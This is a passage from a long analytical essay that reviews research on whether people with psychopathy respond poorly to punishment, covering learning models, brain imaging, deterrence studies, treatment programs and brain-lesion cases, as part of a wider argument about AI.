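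Even a correct estimate of the learning rate would not show why someone learns slowly. A man who has a typical learning rate but notices only one loss in five would, on average, have the same expectations as the slow learner. The attention problem Newman proposed could therefore look like slow learning in this model.

Low punishment sensitivity is also easy to confuse with a low β, which means that expectations have a weak influence on choice. If losses mattered fully to someone but his β was 0.93 instead of 3, he would press as often as the indifferent learner. Adding rewards to the game would help distinguish the two, because a person who was indifferent only to losses would still usually choose the larger of two rewards, while a person with a low β would often choose the smaller one.

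### What fitted models have found

To use such a model, researchers record a person's choices over many trials and find the parameter values that best explain them. *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy* did this with Japanese university students. In the first experiment, 21 students with high scores for callous and manipulative traits and 22 with low scores saw four abstract images, 60 times each. For two images, the correct choice usually won 10 yen, and for the other two it usually prevented a loss of 10 yen. In each pair, the correct choice was to press a key for one image and not to press it for the other. On one trial in five, the outcomes were reversed.

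The two groups made about the same number of errors. The researchers then estimated separate learning rates for better-than-expected and worse-than-expected outcomes, for both the winning and the losing images. High and low scorers learned about equally fast from losing money, with average rates of 0.16 and 0.15. High scorers learned more slowly from avoiding a loss, with a rate of 0.33 compared with 0.49 for low scorers. The groups did not differ significantly in how much outcomes mattered to them or in their bias toward pressing.

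Losing money changed these students' expectations as much as anyone's, so they were apparently not insensitive to punishment in the usual sense. But they learned less from finding that a choice had avoided a loss. The researchers suggest that this did not affect the number of errors because outcomes were partly random. A student who learned a lot from each avoided loss would also learn too much when a wrong choice happened to avoid one.

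The model had a single sensitivity to gains and losses for each student, so it could not have shown whether a student was indifferent to losses in particular. The researchers tried separate sensitivities, but these did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameter.

The second experiment, with 55 students, only partly repeated the result. Callous traits had almost no relationship with learning from avoided losses (a correlation of -.06), although the expected relationship appeared among students with few impulsive traits. Among anxious students, those with more callous traits learned faster from losses. The researchers tested 21 correlations between personality traits and model parameters and found one that was significant, about as many as chance alone would produce. The experiments show that people can make equal numbers of errors while learning differently, but they are weak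 evidence about how psychopathic traits affect learning.

A person might also learn what to expect and then not use that knowledge. Brazil, Hunt and colleagues (2013), in *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information*, studied this in 36 women from the general population. Each woman repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle. Each rectangle showed how many points she would win if its color was correct. She could use recent results to judge which color was more likely to be correct. She also received advice that supposedly came from a partner but actually came from a computer. The reliability of this advice changed during the game.

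The model assumed that every woman learned the odds equally well, and estimated how much she relied on what she had learned. Women who described themselves as less anxious or more fearless relied less on recent results, with correlations of about -.35. Those who described themselves as less anxious or more confident in their ability to charm and manipulate people relied less on the advice. Women who relied little on either would tend to choose by the points on offer and give less weight to the odds.

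The model did not estimate individual learning rates, so a woman who had learned slowly could be mistaken for one who ignored what she knew. Brazil and colleagues checked this with a model that did estimate learning rates and got similar results. A more serious problem is that they picked the most promising of eight traits and then tested those traits on the same 36 women, which tends to exaggerate correlations. They did not select coldheartedness, the trait closest to callousness. The game also had no real punishment, since the women lost nothing when they chose wrongly and only missed a win.

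The best learning rate depends on how often conditions change. If a shop has opened every Sunday for years, one closed Sunday is probably an exception, but if its hours keep changing, last Sunday is a better guide than the previous year. So someone who learns well in stable conditions might still be slow to notice that the rules have changed.

In *Dissecting how psychopathic traits are linked to learning in different contexts*, Driessen, Diaconescu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 86 young Dutch adults from the general population. In each of 160 rounds, participants watched a video of an adviser recommending a blue or green card, chose a card and bet 1 to 10 points on it. The cards' odds and the adviser's reliability were each stable in some phases and changeable in others.

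Psychopathic traits had no reliable relationship with overall accuracy, but people with higher total scores were less accurate while the adviser's reliability was changing (a correlation of -.24). The fitted model suggested that this was partly because, in people with more antisocial traits, beliefs about how quickly the adviser was changing had less influence on how they updated their trust in him. The model showed no such weakness for the cards. People with more psychopathic traits followed the advice as often as others and bet about as much.

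If the result is right, such people might be slow to notice that a lenient teacher has become strict. But a simpler model that left out beliefs about the rate of change fit the choices about equally well, and the researchers, who describe the findings as exploratory, did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. They also note that participants saw directly which card was correct but had to infer whether the adviser was reliable, so the difficulty may be with indirect information rather than people.

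Driessen and colleagues also recorded participants' brain waves just after each result. Theta waves, which rise and fall four to eight times a second, were stronger over the front of the head after wrong choices than after right ones. People with more psychopathic traits had weaker theta waves (a correlation of -.39 in the 80 people with usable recordings). This was the study's strongest relationship with psychopathic traits, but the researchers calculated it across right and wrong choices together, so it may reflect a weaker response to any feedback, including positive feedback.

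People tend to hold back automatically when something they associate with harm is present, even if it has nothing to do with their choice. For example, a driver may slow down on hearing a siren even though the police are chasing someone else. In *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition*, Geurts, von Borries and colleagues (2022) found that violent offenders with more psychopathic tendencies showed less of this inhibition.

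That result is directly relevant to the argument about AI because the siren's effect is a good example of an affect-like mechanism. The Japanese experiments included a parameter for a similar effect, which showed no relationship with psychopathic traits, but the participants were students, who may vary less in this respect than violent offenders do.

### Blair's account of the brain

James Blair's integrated emotion systems theory, one of the most influential accounts of psychopathy, links the steps in the equation to parts of the brain. In this theory, the amygdala learns which things are good or bad and passes these expectations to the orbitofrontal cortex and the overlapping ventromedial prefrontal cortex, above and behind the eyes. These two regions represent how good or bad each option is. The orbitofrontal cortex and the caudate, a structure deep in the brain, also signal the prediction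 errors that make learning possible.

On this account, weak error signals in psychopathy slow learning in the amygdala, so the prefrontal cortex receives vague expectations and the person chooses badly. He may still react sensibly to a punishment he has just received, but he lacks a lasting expectation that the action will turn out badly. This would fit Cleckley's young woman, who behaved well for a time after being caught and then started again. The theory also draws on similarities between people with psychopathy and patients with prefrontal injuries.

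Unlike Lykken's account, this one predicts trouble learning from rewards as well as punishments. It would explain why the English prisoners who chose between pairs of objects seemed to make more errors than other men even when both objects won points.

Brain scans could in principle help distinguish the learners in the worked example. By the third loss, the typical learner mostly expects it, and his prediction error is only −0.25. The slow learner is still surprised, with an error of −0.81, while the indifferent learner's error is −0.08. A stronger brain response to a repeated punishment might therefore reflect slower learning, and would not necessarily mean that the punishment mattered more to the person.

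Finger, Marsh and colleagues (2011) tested Blair's account in *Disrupted Reinforcement Signaling in the Orbitofrontal Cortex and Caudate in Youths*, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. They scanned 15 adolescents with serious behavior problems and psychopathic traits and 15 healthy adolescents during a passive avoidance task. Each part of the task used eight drawings. Pressing a button in response to four of them won 100 points, and pressing it for the other four lost 100.

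When the drawings were new, both the adolescents with psychopathic traits and the healthy adolescents pressed for most of the drawings that lost points. Later, those with psychopathic traits still pressed for an average of 1.15 of the four, while the healthy adolescents almost never did (0.05). During the first exposures, when every result was a surprise, the adolescents with psychopathic traits had less activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and caudate. Blair's theory predicts this if their error signals are weak.

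Other results fit the theory less well. The amygdala was less active in these adolescents throughout the task, not particularly during early learning. Another part of their orbitofrontal cortex had a weaker response to rewards but a roughly normal response to punishments. If that response reflects how much an outcome matters, these adolescents undervalued winning, which is nearly the opposite of the idea that people with psychopathy are driven by reward and indifferent to punishment.

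The comparison also cannot show which of the adolescents' problems accounted for the differences. Ten of the 15 with psychopathic traits had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, compared with none of the healthy group, and the study had no group with behavior problems but few psychopathic traits. However, the main differences remained when the researchers repeated the analysis without the seven adolescents who took medication.

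### More activity after punishment

The 2015 study by Gregory and colleagues included the comparison group that the study of adolescents lacked. They scanned 12 violent offenders who had both antisocial personality disorder and psychopathy, 20 who had the disorder without psychopathy, and 18 men who were not offenders. Each man saw pairs of drawings and learned which one won points. After 20 or 25 trials the computer switched the outcomes without warning, so the drawing that had been winning now usually lost.

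In an earlier, self-paced version of the task, men with psychopathy learned the first rule normally but had trouble after the switch. The scanner version was designed to be easier, with more frequent and consistent feedback, because large differences in errors between groups would have made their brain activity harder to compare. All three groups made similar numbers of errors.

The posterior cingulate cortex, a region toward the back of the brain, helps track value and detect unexpected changes. It was less active after punished errors than after rewarded correct choices in the offenders without psychopathy and the non-offenders, but more active after punished errors in the men with psychopathy. The anterior insula, which responds to unpleasant outcomes and errors, was also more active in these men than in the other offenders.

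Gregory and colleagues concluded that men with psychopathy noticed punishment and changed their choices, but that their brains processed it unusually, so they were not simply insensitive to it. This is hard to reconcile with the view that psychopathy is a missing punishment signal. However, the brain region involved may normally mark a disappointing result with a drop in activity. If so, higher activity could mean that part of the error signal was missing, and the men may have relied on something else to perform as well as the other participants.

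The experiment cannot settle the matter because, as Gregory and colleagues acknowledge, their comparison does not separate the value a man expected from his surprise at the outcome. The comparison also subtracts the response to rewards from the response to punishments, so an unusual response to either could produce a difference. The researchers had predicted similar differences in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and caudate, which are more prominent in Blair's theory, but found none. The task was designed to be easy, so the equal error rates are weak evidence that the men would respond normally to penalties elsewhere.

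Still, the offenders without psychopathy resembled the non-offenders, even though as many offenders without psychopathy as with it had a history of drug or alcohol disorders. So antisocial behavior and drug use do not easily explain the result. The main weakness is that the result depends on 12 men.

Research on rewards is no more consistent. *Psychopathic traits modulate brain responses to drug cues in incarcerated offenders* describes a prison study by Pujara and colleagues. Among prisoners who scored at least 30 on the PCL-R, those with higher scores had more activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, for gains relative to losses. They may have responded more to winning money or less to losing it. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits*, Pujara and colleagues linked this activity to all dimensions of psychopathy, whereas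 another team linked increased activity before an expected reward only to impulsive and antisocial traits.

Zhang, Aloi and colleagues (2023) studied 101 adolescents with serious behavior problems and 77 without in *Dysfunction in differential reward-punishment responsiveness in conduct disorder*. Unusual differences between their brain responses to reward and punishment were related to callous-unemotional traits but not to irritability. This supports Blair's general view that callousness involves a problem with learning from outcomes, but does not show that the problem is specific to punishment.

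### How reliable are the brain findings?

Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, examined whether review articles accurately represent brain research on psychopathy. They collected 38 studies of brain structure in adults assessed with Hare's checklists, which together reported 791 results, about 64% of them null. In 45 reviews of the same research, only 9% of the reported results were null.

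The amygdala, the starting point of Blair's account, shows how misleading this can be. The original studies reported 13 results for its size or shape, and six were null. The others included four reductions in volume and one enlargement. The reviews mentioned amygdala findings 116 times, and only three of those mentions were of null results. A judge or psychologist who read only the reviews would have thought the evidence was nearly unanimous.

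Larsen, in *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, adds that 19 of the 45 reviews reported no null results. He suspects that researchers were making their field look better than it is, though he accepts that some may have overlooked the null results. He concludes that there is no reliable evidence linking psychopathy, as measured by Hare's checklist, to any brain abnormality.

The count is better evidence of biased reviewing than of normal brains. If psychopathy had no relationship with brain structure and researchers reported everything they tested, about 5% of results would be significant by chance. In the original studies, 36% were. Selective publication, flexible analysis and the single study that supplied 130 of the 284 significant results could explain much of that gap, but the count can't show that they explain all of it. The studies measured the size and shape of brain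 regions, which may be normal even if the regions respond unusually to punishment.

*Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 studies of adults and found that 85% of 1,573 tests in the middle part of the frontal lobes were null. This area includes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where Blair's theory predicts a problem. Of the 455 tests of activity in that region, 406 were null, 34 found less activity in people with more psychopathic traits, and 15 found more.

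Many of those tests came from studies of facial expressions, moral judgment or pictures of drugs, so they provide little evidence about punishment. But 11 studies, including those by Gregory and Pujara, used tasks involving reward, punishment or threat learning. Of their 34 tests in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, 32 were null, one found less activity and one found more.

The significant results were also scattered. Deming and colleagues examined 22 locations that researchers had labeled as ventromedial prefrontal cortex and linked to total psychopathy scores. Only seven lay mostly inside that region. If psychopathy involved a consistent fault there, the locations should cluster together.

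There may be a small real difference in activity in this region. Among the third of studies with the most participants, 82% of tests of this activity were null, compared with 94% among the third with the fewest. A weak effect would produce this pattern, which is the reverse of the one in Larsen's review of empathy.

Larsen worked on both of these brain reviews and is a critic of the whole diagnosis, so readers might suspect a bias against finding differences. But two of the researchers on the second review, Philip Deming and Michael Koenigs, had reported differences before. Their meta-analysis, *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, combined only studies that analyzed the whole brain. It found unusually high activity in the upper part of the medial frontal cortex, where an earlier meta-analysis had found unusually low activity. When Deming, Koenigs and their colleagues also included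 studies of selected regions, they found no consistent pattern.

Neither review directly tests the main findings on punishment. Both excluded adolescents, and the review of brain activity did not cover the posterior cingulate cortex, where Gregory and colleagues found their clearest difference. But the reviews show that striking results in this field often fail to replicate, which is a good reason not to rely on an unreplicated scan of 12 men. For the argument about AI, the brain evidence is too inconsistent to establish that people with psychopathy lack a punishment signal, and the best study of adults suggests that at least some have one.

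The best way to change a person's behavior would depend on which explanation is right. A slow learner should eventually respond to frequent, consistent penalties. Someone who hardly minds a penalty would change little if it were repeated, but might respond to a larger one or to losing something he cares about. A hasty person may already know what will happen and need time to stop and think.

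## Prison, discipline and treatment

Judges and parents usually choose a penalty without knowing which kind of learner will receive it. Criminologists distinguish two ways a penalty might work. General deterrence is the effect of the threat, as when a man leaves a coat on the rack because he knows the shop prosecutes thieves. Specific deterrence is the effect of the punishment itself, as when he steals the coat, pays the fine and never steals again. Premise 2, that punishment restrains people with psychopathy poorly, could be true of only one kind of deterrence.

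Nagin, in *Deterrence*, describes three parts of the threat of punishment. Certainty is the probability of a penalty if someone commits the crime, severity is how unpleasant the penalty is, and immediacy is how soon it follows. A person weighs these against what he expects to gain from the crime.

Suppose a coat is worth $120 to a man and the fine for stealing it is $1,000. If he thinks he has a 15% chance of paying the fine, the expected cost is $150 and the theft isn't worth it. If he thinks the chance is 10%, the expected cost is $100 and the theft is worth it. It is also worth it at 15% if he would enjoy the excitement as much as an extra $40. In both cases the fine fails to deter him, even if he minds losing $1,000 as much as anyone does.

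Harsher punishment deters crime less than one might expect, even among ordinary people. Penalties for most crimes rise sharply when a teenager becomes a legal adult, but a careful study of criminal records in Florida, which Nagin reviews, found no detectable drop in offending at 18. In another study, young men thought their chance of jail for stealing a car rose by about 5 percentage points when they came of age, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. The chance of getting caught has a much stronger effect. The English prisoners who responded alike to small and large losses of points may therefore have resembled most teenagers in their weak response to severity.

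Prison also does little to deter the people sent there from offending again. Nagin and two colleagues concluded that prison, compared with penalties such as probation, has no effect on later crime or increases it slightly. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the research agency of the US Department of Justice, suggests that prisoners learn criminal methods from each other and that time inside may make the prospect of going back less frightening. So when a man with psychopathy reoffends after prison, he is failing to respond to a punishment that does not reliably deter other people either.

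### Perceived risk and reward

Much of the evidence on psychopathic traits and deterrence comes from one project, Pathways to Desistance. Its researchers recruited 1,354 teenagers in Arizona and Philadelphia, nearly all guilty of felonies, and interviewed them repeatedly for seven years. *The role of arrest risk perception formation in the association between psychopathy* (Altikriti, Nedelec and Silver, 2021) found that participants with more psychopathic traits thought arrest less likely (a standardized coefficient of -.31). Their lower perceived risk seemed to explain only a little of their aggression, with an indirect effect of .05, compared with .26 for the relationship between psychopathic traits and aggressive offending.

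These teenagers may have judged the risk accurately. Someone who has stolen twenty times and been punished once has learned from experience that theft is fairly safe. A low estimate could also come from Newman's attention problem or from slow learning after an arrest, and the interviews cannot distinguish these explanations.

Psychopathic traits also seem to raise the expected gain from crime. In *Predicting the Thrill* (Smith, Simmons and colleagues, 2025), 1,009 boys from the same project rated how much of a thrill they got from crimes such as fighting, armed robbery, shoplifting and vandalism. With other influences held constant, boys with more callous-unemotional traits found violent crime, but not other crime, more thrilling. Impulsive and irresponsible boys found both kinds of crime more thrilling.

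The evidence for a difference between violent and other crime is weaker than it looks. Before the adjustments, callous-unemotional traits had almost the same correlation with the thrill of violent crime (.34) as with that of other crime (.33). The questionnaire for impulsive traits also included questions about love of excitement, so its relationship with thrill partly reflects that overlap. Most of the boys did not find crime very exciting, and average scores stayed below 3 at every age on a scale where 10 meant a great deal of fun.

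Neither result shows how much a person changes when the risk changes, which is what premise 2 is about. *Revisiting the generality of rational choice theory* (2020) comes closer. It followed 1,307 serious young offenders, apparently from the same project, and compared each of them with themselves at other times. Those with elevated psychopathy were more motivated by the rewards they saw in crime and also more deterred by the risks.

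This is the opposite of what premise 2 predicts. On this evidence, a teenager with many psychopathic traits may start with a low estimate of his chance of arrest, but if that estimate rises, he cuts back on crime more than others do. He may have been committing more crimes and so had more to cut. His offending could also be what changes the estimate, since a few months of successful burglary would make anyone think the police were less of a threat. Even so, a group unaffected by punishment should not show this pattern.

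In an online survey for *Beyond legal deterrence*, Macías-Vasileff, Bogaerts and colleagues (2025) asked 865 people, mostly Europeans, what they would do on a day when all crime was legal. About half said they would commit minor offenses such as theft, but at most 4.3% said they would commit any particular violent or sexual crime. People with more psychopathic traits were more willing to offend, and these traits predicted willingness better than low self-control did.

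The answers from people with psychopathic traits suggest that the law may restrain them in the way conscience or sympathy restrains others. If the law had no effect on their behavior, suspending it for a day should make no difference to them. But the survey did not measure what the same people would do on an ordinary day, and some of them may already shoplift. Respondents also faced no consequences for saying yes to a crime in an online questionnaire.

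There is less evidence on the severity and speed of punishment. Hare proposed that in people with psychopathy, fear rises steeply only when a threat is close. If he is right, speed would be especially important for them, but criminologists have rarely studied speed in anyone, partly because it is hard to measure.

### Drug problems after a violent injury

People who use drugs may lose money, friends and health. These losses are punishments even though no court imposes them, so someone who is insensitive to punishment should be slower to stop. James and Thomson (2026), in *Psychopathy Facets Differentially Predict Drug- and Alcohol-Related Problems Following Violent Injury*, followed 106 adults for six months after a Virginia hospital treated them for gunshot wounds, beatings and other violent injuries. The patients rated their own psychopathic traits at the start and reported drug and alcohol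 problems at the start and end.

Patients with stronger affective traits of psychopathy, such as callousness and lack of remorse, had more drug problems six months later, even after the researchers controlled for their earlier problems and other traits of psychopathy. James and Thomson suggest that the harm drugs cause may have less emotional effect on such people and so do less to change their behavior.

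The effect was modest. A patient one standard deviation higher on affective traits would score about 0.6 points higher on a 10-point scale of drug problems. All four groups of psychopathic traits correlated similarly with later drug problems (.35 to .43) and overlapped so heavily that it is hard to be sure which one mattered.

The alcohol results are also hard to explain if callous people fail to learn from harm. Such people should persist with drinking as well, but antisocial traits predicted alcohol problems and affective traits did not. James and Thomson suggest that illegal drugs bring quicker and harsher consequences than alcohol, though they acknowledge that this explanation is speculative.

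The study also did not record what harm drugs had done to each patient or whether he blamed drugs for his injury. A man shot by a stranger, for example, would have had no particular reason to connect his injury with cocaine. Fewer than half of the 488 patients who enrolled took part in the follow-up, and those who dropped out had more psychopathic traits and worse drug and alcohol problems. The result is compatible with insensitivity to natural consequences, but the study did not directly test for that insensitivity.

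### Why people reoffend

People with psychopathy commit a great deal of violence. Chinchilla and colleagues cite a study in Great Britain in which people with psychopathy made up 0.7% of the population but accounted for 17.5% of violent incidents over five years, 25 times their share of the population. In an American study that followed psychiatric patients for a year after they left the hospital, 50% of those with psychopathy committed a violent act, compared with 22% of the others.

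In *Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths*, Rice, Harris and Cormier (1992) followed a comparison group of offenders, most of whom had served prison sentences, for about ten years. Of those with psychopathy, 90% committed another offense and 55% committed a violent one, compared with 58% and 39% of the others.

A higher reoffending rate among psychopathic prisoners than among other prisoners does not show that prison had less effect on them. Suppose a sentence reduces everyone's chance of reoffending by a quarter. A man who would otherwise have had an 80% chance now has a 60% chance, and a man who would have had a 40% chance now has a 30% chance. The first man is still twice as likely to reoffend, although prison reduced his risk by the same proportion and by more percentage points.

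Many things besides insensitivity could give people with psychopathy a higher starting point. They tend to begin using drugs earlier and to have more symptoms of dependence, which could lead them to commit crimes for money. They may have criminal friends who bring them opportunities, or few job skills. *Do psychopathic traits predict criminal activity?* (2022) reports that, among young offenders, psychopathy's apparent effect on crime was twice as large when the analysis left out cognitive and other skills. People with psychopathy may also gain more money or excitement from crime.

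*Influence of psychopathic traits on desistance factors from criminal behavior* followed 165 young offenders for ten years. Their psychopathic traits declined with age but stayed strongly related to delinquency. Turning points such as getting a job or having a child did not explain or weaken this relationship. Something about people with these traits keeps them offending, but it may not be their response to punishment.

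The checklist itself adds to the difference, because it counts earlier offending, and people with long records tend to reoffend whatever their personality.

A proper test would compare how much the same sanction changes behavior in people with and without psychopathy. *Probation Intensity, Self-Reported Offending, and Psychopathy in Juveniles on Probation* (Wagoner, Schubert and Mulvey, 2015) reports a similar comparison of 859 of the Pathways teenagers. Those who saw their probation officers more often did not commit fewer crimes, and the same was true of the 13.5% with high psychopathy scores. *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*, by Loughran, Brame and colleagues, found no meaningful reduction in offending after harsher punishments, such as longer stays in an institution, among the project's teenagers as a whole.

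Because these sanctions have so little effect on anyone, they can't show who is unusually insensitive to them. Researchers would need a penalty that works on most offenders. The best candidate in Nagin's review is the threat of jail for people who had not paid their fines. Even a short stay was a powerful incentive to pay when it was imminent and nearly certain, but the review does not report separate results for people with psychopathy.

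### Discipline in childhood

Parents can punish within seconds and do it consistently, so childhood offers a better test than prison. In *Ineffective Parenting and Childhood Conduct Problems* (1997), Wootton, Frick and colleagues studied 136 children whose families had sought help at a clinic and 30 volunteers, all aged 6 to 13. Among children without marked callous-unemotional traits, those whose parents disciplined them inconsistently or harshly, supervised them poorly or were less involved had more behavior problems. Children with marked traits had many behavior problems regardless of the parenting they received.

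The study's measure combined discipline with supervision, praise and involvement, so any insensitivity it shows is to good parenting in general rather than to discipline specifically. The study also took its measurements at one point in time. Parents of a very difficult child may try everything and end up with a mixture of strict and lax habits, which would hide any benefit of the good ones.

In *The Treatment of Conduct Problems in Children With Callous-Unemotional Traits*, Hawes and Dadds (2005) tested the effects of changing discipline by training the parents of 56 young boys with serious behavior problems. The parents first learned to praise and reward good behavior, and later to use time-out, which means briefly removing a child from anything enjoyable after he misbehaves.

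Boys with and without callous-unemotional traits improved about equally while their parents were learning to use rewards. When the parents added time-out, the boys without the traits improved further, but the callous boys gained little. The callous boys also reacted to time-out with less emotion, and they were doing worse six months after the program. Differences in how well parents carried out the training did not explain the callous boys' poorer results.

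This fits premise 2 better than any other evidence from outside the laboratory, because the penalty was quick, the boys were too young to have been affected by years of drugs and prison, and the same boys responded to something else. Premise 3 would predict their weak emotional reaction.

This result has other possible explanations. Time-out always came second, so the callous boys may have reached the limit of what any training could do for them in a few weeks. Time-out may also be a weak punishment for a boy who doesn't much mind being alone, and he might respond well to losing a toy. The study included only 56 boys, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

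### The therapeutic community at Penetanguishene

A 1992 study by Rice and colleagues was for decades the best-known evidence that people with psychopathy cannot change, or change only for the worse. It evaluated a therapeutic community, a program in which patients are largely responsible for treating each other, at a maximum-security hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario. The 176 treated men had spent at least two years there. The researchers matched most of them with untreated offenders of similar age, criminal history and most recent offense, and scored psychopathy from hospital files.

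Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey (2002), in *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients*, give the results for each group:

| Group | Any new offense | Violent offense |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, treated | 87% | 77% |
| Psychopathy, untreated | 90% | 55% |
| No psychopathy, treated | 44% | 22% |
| No psychopathy, untreated | 58% | 39% |

The program seemed to make men without psychopathy less violent and men with psychopathy more violent. Many readers concluded that therapy teaches psychopaths to manipulate people better.

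But few therapists would recognize this as therapy. The men could not refuse or drop out, and they had little professional supervision. Groups of them spent up to two weeks naked in a windowless room called the Total Encounter Capsule, where they were fed through tubes in the wall. Staff gave men with psychopathy LSD, alcohol and other drugs to break down their glibness and make them anxious. In a later lawsuit, *Barker v. Barker*, the judge also described a program of strict physical discipline (Morgan, 2020).

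Twenty-eight former patients brought the lawsuit, and Morgan held two of the psychiatrists and the Ontario government liable. He ruled that degrading the patients was "part of the design" of the programs rather than a side effect, according to northeastNOW's *Psychiatrists, Ontario government liable for horrific patient abuse* (2020).

The hospital sent men with psychopathy to the disciplinary program and to seclusion more often than the other men. The men punished most were also more likely to reoffend. The punishment may not have worked, or it may have made them worse, or the most violent men may simply have misbehaved both in the hospital and afterward. Skeem and colleagues point out that nobody seems to have checked whether the program's effect on reoffending remained after adjusting for the discipline.

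The study is therefore poor evidence that people with psychopathy are untreatable. If anything, a 22-point rise in violent reoffending suggests that what happens to them in an institution can affect their behavior for years. This is uncertain, because the researchers chose the comparison men afterward and could not match them on everything.

### Rewards at Mendota

The Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center in Wisconsin uses nearly the opposite approach. It takes violent and disruptive boys from the state's juvenile prisons and puts them in small units with many mental-health staff. The staff rate each boy's behavior throughout the day, and good ratings earn him privileges the next day. The program's founders thought that harsh penalties make such boys more defiant, which leads to more penalties, until a boy has nothing left to lose by misbehaving.

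In *Treatment Response of Adolescent Offenders With Psychopathy Features*, Caldwell, Skeem and colleagues (2006) followed 141 boys with high scores on the youth version of Hare's checklist. Fifty-six had received the Mendota program, and 85 the usual treatment in ordinary juvenile institutions. Over about two years, the boys given the usual treatment were more than twice as likely as the Mendota boys to commit a violent offense in the community.

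The researchers did not assign boys to the two groups at random. They adjusted for known differences, but staff may have kept the boys who seemed most likely to benefit. Michael Caldwell also worked at the center, and no independent team has replicated the result. That is a serious gap because programs often do worse when someone other than their developers runs or evaluates them.

If the program works, the rewards may not be the reason, because Mendota boys also had more contact with psychologists, more individual attention and calmer living units. The system also uses punishment, as learning researchers define it. A boy who hits someone on Monday loses video games on Tuesday, which is a small, quick and nearly certain penalty. Mendota may show that boys with psychopathic traits respond to penalties of this kind, provided that good behavior also brings something worth having.

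### Is psychopathy untreatable?

Pessimism about treatment is much older than the Penetanguishene study. In 1946 the psychiatrist Benjamin Karpman called the typical psychopath virtually incurable, and half a century later the psychiatrist Otto Kernberg put the chance of effective treatment at practically zero. This pessimism is plausible because therapy usually depends on honesty, a good relationship with the therapist and a wish to change, and people with psychopathy tend to lack all three.

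Some later studies seemed to support this. Skeem and colleagues describe a study of 278 men in English prisons, some of whom took short courses in anger management and social skills. Overall psychopathy scores made no difference to the effect of the courses. But among men with high Factor 1 scores, 86% of those who took a course were back in court within two years, compared with 59% of those who did not. Hare and his colleagues suggested that the courses had taught these men to exploit people better.

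That explanation does not easily explain why the same pattern appeared for ordinary education and job training, since a carpentry class is unlikely to teach manipulation. The other prisoners did not benefit either, so the courses were probably poor.

In a Canadian prison program for sex offenders, men with high psychopathy scores who behaved well in treatment were more than five times as likely to commit another serious offense as the other men in the program. Their good behavior may be another case of saying the right thing without acting on it, like the promises of Cleckley's young woman. The study shows that therapists should distrust good behavior in treatment, but it had no untreated group, so it can't show that the program failed.

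The psychologist Randall Salekin's 2002 review of 44 studies found that 62% of patients with psychopathy improved with treatment, compared with about 20% in control groups. Therapeutic communities had the lowest improvement rate, at 25%. The 62% average is too optimistic to take at face value, because some studies counted any delinquent teenager as a psychopath and the studies defined improvement in many different ways.

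Skeem and colleagues followed 871 patients who had left psychiatric hospitals, of whom 195 had at least moderately high psychopathy scores. In this high-scoring group, 6% of those who attended seven or more treatment sessions in the first ten weeks were violent in the next ten, compared with 23% of those who attended fewer. The researchers found no evidence that psychopathy, or emotional detachment by itself, reduced the benefit of treatment.

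The 6% was only 2 patients out of 34, and people who keep turning up for appointments may be less violent anyway. The relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as drug problems and employment, but it would narrowly miss statistical significance by the usual two-sided standard. The gap was smaller in later periods and had disappeared by the last one. Attending one to six sessions was no better than attending none, which could mean that treatment has to be intensive, or that attendance was mainly a sign of a more stable life.

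Larsen, who doubts the whole diagnosis, found no evidence in his review that people with psychopathy cannot be treated or that treatment makes them worse. He told the University of Toronto that a growing body of research suggests conventional programs help them. He seems right on the first point. The claim that conventional programs help is promising but rests largely on studies that did not randomly assign people to treatment, and in which those who stayed in treatment may already have been inclined to change.

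Even convincing evidence that treatment works would bear on premise 2 only indirectly, because most therapy is not punishment. Someone might ignore every fine and still change after learning to control his temper or finding a job he likes. Someone else might get nothing from therapy but give up burglary because the police had started watching his street.

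## Loss of emotion after brain damage

People with psychopathy have usually been callous and impulsive since they were young, so researchers usually can't compare their behavior with an earlier, normal period. Brain damage sometimes allows that comparison, because it can blunt the emotions of an adult who used to feel and behave normally. If such a person still reasons well but loses restraint, the lost emotion is a plausible cause.

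### Elliot

The best-known case is a man whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio calls Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994) and whom scientific papers call EVR. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) recount in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that he was prudent and responsible until age 35, when surgeons removed a brain tumor. The operation left damage on both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where Blair's theory locates part of the problem in psychopathy. Elliot became so unreliable and disorganized that he lost his job. He went bankrupt in an ill-advised business, his marriage ended, he began a short-lived relationship with a disreputable partner, and he eventually had to move in with his parents.

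His intelligence, memory, language and attention were normal or better. In one test of social understanding, he heard that a bank teller had given a customer too much money, and he described what might happen next. He mentioned consequences more often than the comparison group did. On a dilemma about whether to steal a drug for a dying wife, he scored between the fourth and fifth of five stages of moral reasoning. Only about one in nine middle-class American men reaches the fifth stage by the age of 36.

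Damasio eventually noticed that Elliot showed no distress when describing his own ruin. After looking at pictures of burning houses and injured people, Elliot said that such subjects had once stirred strong emotions in him but no longer did. Damasio summed up his condition as "to know but not to feel".

Elliot's case seems to fit the argument about AI only partly, because he had as much trouble choosing as holding back. In one session he produced a long list of sensible options and then remarked, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" Damasio does not portray him as cruel or manipulative, and he harmed himself most. In that respect he resembles Cleckley's young woman more than an offender who robs people for gain.

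By 1994 Damasio had studied 12 patients with similar damage, and all of them made bad decisions and had flat emotions. That doesn't prove that one caused the other, because an injury to one part of the brain can disrupt two separate abilities. These patients hadn't lost all emotion, either. Schneider and Koenigs report that many become irritable and easily frustrated, and that experiments on their emotions have had conflicting results. In one, patients felt less regret than other people after a losing gamble. In another they felt a normal amount of regret, and in a third they had more negative emotions in general.

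### The somatic marker hypothesis

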